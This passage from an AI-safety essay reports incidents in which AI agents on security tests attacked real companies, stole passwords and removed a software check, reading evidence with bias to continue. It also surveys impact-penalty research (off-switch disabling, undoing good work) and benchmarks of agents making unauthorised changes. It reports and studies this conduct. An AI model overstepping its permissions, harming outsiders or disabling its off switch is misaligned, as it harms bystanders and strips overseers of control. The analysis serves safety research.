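Opus 4.7 and the research model wanted the information on their victims' computers, so these are cases of use. In the package case, the security company was first harmed as a side effect of an attack on somebody else, and Mythos 5 didn't know the company existed. The company became a resource when its passwords turned out to be useful to the plan, though nothing else about it had changed. People living next to an AI's factories could go from being harmed as a side effect to being used as a resource just as quickly.

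In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational mistake than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, which adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, Anthropic says it relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

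The best evidence for this comes from rerunning the models from partway through each incident and changing what they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise that the internet was real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept going in most of the reruns.

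An agent that cares about its victims can still harm them if it doubts that they are real. Suppose an agent values passing its test at 1 and sparing a real company at 0.5, and attacking the company would raise its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, a gain worth 0.05. If the agent is sure the company is real, the expected harm is 0.5, so it holds back. If it thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the company is real, the expected harm is 0.005, so it attacks. An agent that wants to pass therefore has a motive to believe that the company is probably not real.

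Matolcsi hopes for the opposite from his simulation wager, in which an AI that might be in a simulation treats people well in case someone is watching. Mythos 5 took the same possibility as permission, probably because it expected the designers of a security test to reward finding the flag, whereas Matolcsi's AI would expect its simulators to reward kindness.

| Case | Kind of harm | Likely reason the agent went ahead |
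|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Use | Many agents knew it was real but gave it too little weight |
| Software project (AISI) | Removal of a check, and attempted use of the project's users | Unclear, because AISI doesn't know when the agent understood |
| Opus 4.7 | Use | Knew the company was real but assumed it had permission |
| Mythos 5 | Side effect, then use | Said it was in a simulation, but read the evidence with a bias |
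| Research model | Use | Did not recognise the company as real until late |

In these cases, the agents harmed outsiders mostly because the outsiders had something that looked useful, whereas in Soares's version of the argument, side effects would cause most of the harm. None of the cases clearly involves an agent that gave its victims no weight at all.

### From these agents to a superintelligence

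All of these agents had been instructed to break into something as part of a test. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and it found nothing else as serious when it searched about 481 million other records, most of them from training and testing. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often an agent with an innocent task would harm outsiders. Researchers can study that more directly in controlled tests of side effects.

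The agents also had much more to lose by holding back than a superintelligence would. Many of them thought that their puzzles were impossible, so they expected to fail if they left Hugging Face alone. If an agent thought that the attack gave it even a 5 per cent chance of turning failure into success, holding back would have meant giving up 250 million times the share that a patient superintelligence would give up by waiting a year. An AI that robs a company to pass a test might still leave the Earth its sunlight if that meant giving up so little. But many agents joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something interesting, which suggests that they didn't need much of a reason.

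Stealing data is far less serious than killing people. The agent that left Hugging Face's machines running seems to have been willing to do one kind of damage but not another, and other agents might have shown more restraint if lives had been at stake. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

Newer models may behave better. In Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The later models acted this way only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do to a real company. The improvement also hasn't been steady, since Mythos 5 came after Opus 4.7 and worried Anthropic more.

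In every case, people could still intervene. Hugging Face locked the agents out, a maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI shut down its machines. The agents that showed some restraint did so while humans controlled the computers they ran on. Once an AI no longer depended on people, it would matter a great deal whether its restraint came from concern for others or from habits suited to a world run by people.

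## Designing agents that limit their side effects

An AI that cared about nobody might still leave people alone if its objective included a penalty for changing the world more than its task requires. Researchers have tried giving agents such a penalty, called an impact measure, in the hope that developers could make an agent safe without first teaching it everything people value. If an impact measure worked on a superintelligence, premise 5 of the argument about resources, that nothing else makes the AI hold back, would be false.

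### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that saves even a little time. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall. Nobody can list everything that could go wrong, and the robot ignores whatever the designer leaves out, as in the theorem about omitted variables.

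Amodei and colleagues suggest a general penalty for side effects because they are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues also expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, since the present state of the world may already reflect what people want.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests penalising influence. A cleaning robot, for example, shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to spill it. But influence is hard to measure. One existing measure, empowerment, tracks how precisely an agent's actions control the future. A button that cuts power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove its own option to smash it later.

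### Comparison with a world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had superintelligence in mind from the start. They wanted an AI that would make a few more paperclips and otherwise disturb nothing, instead of colonising other planets for their metal. It would maximise:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on its task, R is its impact, and μ sets how much the impact matters. The score u has a ceiling that the AI can easily get close to, so no number of paperclips could make up for a huge impact.

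To estimate R, the AI compares the world in which people switched it on with the world in which they tried and failed. The start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the second world is always possible. Each world is described by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, closing figures on the Shanghai stock exchange and how fast Jupiter's moon Io rotates. The variables needn't matter in themselves, as long as there are so many that the AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them.

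In one version, R is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. This R can be tiny even when the AI changes everything. Suppose that without the AI the world would end up in one of a million equally likely combinations, and that with the AI it would end up in one of a million completely different ones, also equally likely. No combination's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is only a millionth. Adding up all the changes, instead of taking the largest, would fix this.

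It is harder to get useful work out of an AI designed to have little impact. If it did anything noticeable, people would talk about it, and the news might affect economic policy or the future of AI research. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two such AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser would miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Since both AIs are actually on, the laser hits the asteroid. The plan fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

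### What the agent can still do

Later measures look at how an action changes the agent's options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the states of the world that an agent could still bring about. Once the vase is broken, every state with an intact vase is out of reach. Their penalty, relative reachability, is the average loss over all N states:

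d = (1/N) × sum over states of max(reachability without the action − reachability after it, 0)

If we ignore everything else, a room with two vases has four possible states: both vases intact, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. At the start, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3/4. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can restore the original room, gives the maximum penalty in both cases. Under that measure, an agent that had already broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

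The agent subtracts a weighted penalty for side effects from its reward, so a large enough reward can still justify an irreversible change. Without this trade-off, an agent could not make an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer gives the agent a list of these auxiliary goals, and the agent's adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is:

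R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task, and λ is the strength of the penalty. ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. The top of the fraction adds up how much the action changes these scores compared with doing nothing, and dividing by the bottom puts the total on a standard scale.

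Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far side of a grid. It can get there in four steps by going through a vase, or in six by going around it. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.996, and λ, which scales the penalty for side effects, is 0.67. Both values are Turner and colleagues' defaults. The agent has three auxiliary goals: keeping the vase intact, standing by the window and standing by the door. It could score 10 on each. Breaking the vase reduces the first score to 0 and doesn't change the others, so the penalty is 0.67 × 10/30, or about 0.22. For simplicity, ordinary steps incur no penalty.

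| Route | Steps | Reward after delay | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 4 | 0.984 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Around the vase | 6 | 0.976 | 0 | 0.98 |

Before the penalty, the shortcut is worth only 0.008 more than the detour, so the agent goes around the vase. If the list contained a hundred goals and only one involved the vase, the penalty would fall to 0.0067 and the agent would go through it. The agent avoids the vase only if more than about one goal in 85 depends on it.

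Turner and colleagues generated goals by giving every state a random score, without singling out vases. Five such goals were enough to prevent the side effect in their test, probably because their worlds were tiny. When a large share of the possible states include the fragile object, destroying it makes almost any random goal harder to achieve. Breaking a single vase in a real city would affect far fewer goals.

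### Choosing the baseline

Researchers first tried these penalties in gridworlds, which are simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time. In one test from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the agent's path to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will stay forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test for language-model agents, the shortcut earns 45 points and the longer route earns 43. A hidden score, which reflects what the designer wants, is 35 for the shortcut and 43 for the longer route. An agent without a penalty takes the shortcut.

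Agents using either relative reachability or Turner's measure passed this test. Much of the difficulty was in choosing the baseline, the state of the world to which the agent compares the results of its actions.

An agent penalised for any change from the starting state may stop people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. But eating the sushi would be irreversible, so agents with either of two such penalties took it off the belt to prevent that change. A powerful agent with this kind of penalty might block every irreversible thing people wanted to do.

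If side effects are measured against what would have happened without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off and broken, so an intact vase counted as a lasting change. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. By the same logic, an AI that had cured a patient would have a reason to let the patient die.

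The third option compares each action with doing nothing for just that step. Turner and colleagues tested it in five gridworlds, each with a different behavior for the agent to avoid: trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
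| Relative reachability, with the never-acted baseline | Off switch, vase |
| Turner's penalty, with the starting state as baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Turner's penalty, with the never-acted baseline | Vase |
| Turner's penalty, for losses of ability only | Off switch |
| Turner's full penalty | None |

The off-switch result is the most relevant to power-seeking, because preventing a shutdown greatly increases what an agent can do. A penalty only for losses of ability doesn't apply to this increase, but Turner's full penalty applies to gains as well.

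The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. The stepwise baseline also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would crash the car. The agent therefore gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

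*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), the test measures side effects by letting the world run on for a while after the agent has finished and averaging its state over that time. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner's penalty with a single auxiliary goal reduced side effects without much loss of reward. This was progress because random levels gave the agent many more ways to do damage. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that the measures still apply only to fairly simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world, which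 an agent operating on the internet can't fully do.

### Setting the strength

The agent breaks the vase if the penalty is too weak and never moves if it is too strong. In the worked example, it breaks the vase if the penalty weight λ is below about 0.024. In Turner's gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

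Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the same procedure and thought it unsafe. The designers might weaken the penalty a million times while the AI did nothing, then find that the next reduction made it dangerous, having skipped the range in which it would be useful and safe. There might be no such range if everything the AI could do would have a large impact.

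The gridworld tests made this problem easier than it would be in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried each penalty at eight strengths and kept the strength with the best hidden score. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but the hidden score included the designer's full preferences, which an impact measure is supposed to work without. Researchers can also rerun a simulation as often as they like after an agent breaks a vase, but they couldn't try again if a superintelligence escaped their control on the first attempt.

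### Successors and helpers

A penalty must also cover whatever the agent builds. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI calculates its penalty from its own predictions, so rewriting the part that makes those predictions might shrink the penalty without reducing the impact. They answer that an AI committed to low impact would try to ensure that its future copies have low impact too, but they don't find this fully reassuring. They also warn that an agent with this kind of goal will tend to change it if it can.

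Turner's penalty has a different weakness. It tracks only the agent's own abilities. Suppose the agent builds a helper that has no such penalty and gathers sunlight to make paperclips. If the helper leaves the agent as able to pursue its auxiliary goals as before, the penalty for building it is close to zero, however much the helper changes the world.

Many AIs that each have a small impact could also have a large one together. If a thousand AIs each warmed the same river by a hundredth of a degree, the combined warming could kill the fish. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they say this patches one problem and doesn't prove that no others remain.

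### Whether a penalty would protect the solar system

Suppose a superintelligence is subject to Turner's penalty and could start building a Dyson swarm either today or tomorrow. The swarm would help with nearly every auxiliary goal, so if the AI did nothing today, its best plan for each of those goals would be to start tomorrow. A day's delay loses only about one part in 1.8 trillion of the Sun's remaining light, so starting today hardly changes what the AI could achieve, and the penalty is negligible. The penalty discourages an agent from *gaining* the ability to take the Sun's energy, but this AI already has that ability.

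Turner and colleagues found a small version of this problem in the off-switch test. When the agent could disable the switch either now or one step later, the penalty for disabling it now was 1 instead of 250. They fixed this by comparing what would happen after each choice if the agent then did nothing for several more steps. That works for an off switch because the agent soon shuts down and can no longer disable it, but it wouldn't work for the Sun, which would still be there after a long wait.

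Even so, the penalty might save the people on Earth, because killing everyone would ruin any auxiliary goal that required living humans. Suppose that the AI's project is worth 1 to it and λ is 0.67. Waiting a year to spare people would reduce the project's value to a patient AI by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it should wait if more than about one auxiliary goal in three billion needs people. In the vase example, the threshold was one goal in 85, because going around the vase used up a much larger share of the agent's reward.

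A superintelligence, however, might be able to undo far more than we can. If it stored a scan of everyone's brain and body and could rebuild them later, it could kill them all and still be able to reach goals that involve people. Both the relative reachability penalty and Turner's penalty would then be small. The more capable the agent, the fewer of its actions are irreversible, so these measures offer less protection against the systems that pose the greatest danger.

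Armstrong and Levinstein's measure does better here. Without the AI there would be no swarm, and billions of people would be going about their lives, so the difference in R would be enormous. With a bounded task and a high enough μ, the AI would leave the solar system alone. But it would also have a reason to undo its good work, and its designers would have to set μ correctly without a safe way to test the value.

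Naiff and Goel reviewed the field in *Low-impact agency* (2023) and found that a formal definition of low impact was still elusive. Turner writes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that he has a method for reducing an agent's impact but none that reliably prevents power-seeking.

These methods also assume that developers could write a penalty into an AI's goals. A gridworld agent calculates its penalty at every step because the formula is in its program, but a language model has no such formula, so its developers would have to train it to be cautious.

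### Side effects in language-model agents

Recent tests measure how often agents do things nobody asked for while carrying out ordinary work. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the agents in these tests have harmless tasks.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each task had a list of the changes that the user had authorised, and a program compared that list with what the agent did. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject, so the agent should ask which one to forward. In another, the agent should reply to a customer without changing a related internal record.

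The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent also included an unauthorised change. The rate was highest when requests were ambiguous. The agents acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of those runs, despite an instruction to ask, compared with a rate of 8.4 per cent on the other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overall rate, at 5.5 per cent, and Qwen 3.5 Plus had the highest, at 25.9 per cent, though Qwen completed slightly more tasks than Gemini.

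Most of these agents guessed what the user wanted or tried to be more helpful than the user had asked, so they were probably not indifferent to anyone. The test also counts breaches of permission whether or not they cause harm, and an extra comment on an internal record may do no damage. If only changes that people outside the organisation could see are counted, the overall rate halves to 7.6 per cent.

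Coding agents can do more damage, because they can delete files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested four agent products in 500 situations where a harmless request could lead an agent to exceed its permissions. *SNARE* (2026) extended this work to 10,000 runs and found that agents overreached in 19.51 per cent of them. It used situations designed to bring out this behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is presumably lower.

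*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to testing what an AI would give up to spare people. Its agents can avoid killing animals only by using extra fuel, and their task never mentions the animals. The design separates what a model says about animals from how much fuel it will use to protect them. A similar test that varied the amount of extra fuel needed could estimate how much weight an agent gives to bystanders, although an agent might behave differently when the stakes were real.

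Some methods reduce side effects. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents ask one another for favours, some of which can harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. *RLVP* (2026) penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database, during training. Harmful actions fell by about five-sixths with no measurable loss of success, but the model was so small that it rarely solved those tasks anyway.

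In both cases, the designers specified the harm in advance, as if they had told the robot about the vase. This helps with damage that developers can foresee, but it doesn't provide the general caution that impact measures were meant to provide. Caution may also fail to carry over to new situations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained several versions of a small agent, partly on examples of what not to do, and none learned to ask for clarification on ambiguous tasks that it hadn't seen.

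### The price of caution

Safer agents usually get less done. In the experiment with favours, the penalty lowered the share of favours agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by the same amount. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of confirming actions first reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

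Suppose such a policy cuts unauthorised changes from 20 to 8 in every 100 tasks but leaves 15 more tasks unfinished. It prevents 12 unauthorised changes and loses 15 finished tasks, so it is worthwhile only if an unauthorised change does at least 1.25 times as much harm as a finished task does good. A bank would probably accept this trade-off for payments, but someone sorting holiday photographs might not. A company also has less reason to accept it when the harm falls on strangers instead of customers.

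Other methods may limit side effects with less loss of usefulness. In the same experiment with favours, an automatic check that showed agents which of their edits had broken something seemed to help them choose safer ways to grant favours without refusing more often. But such a check works only for mistakes that people can detect and repair.

The developer of a superintelligence would decide how strong to make its impact penalty, and would have more to lose than the AI if the penalty slowed the AI's work. A year's delay is almost nothing to a patient AI, but a company whose product took a year longer than its rival's to do the same work could lose most of its customers.
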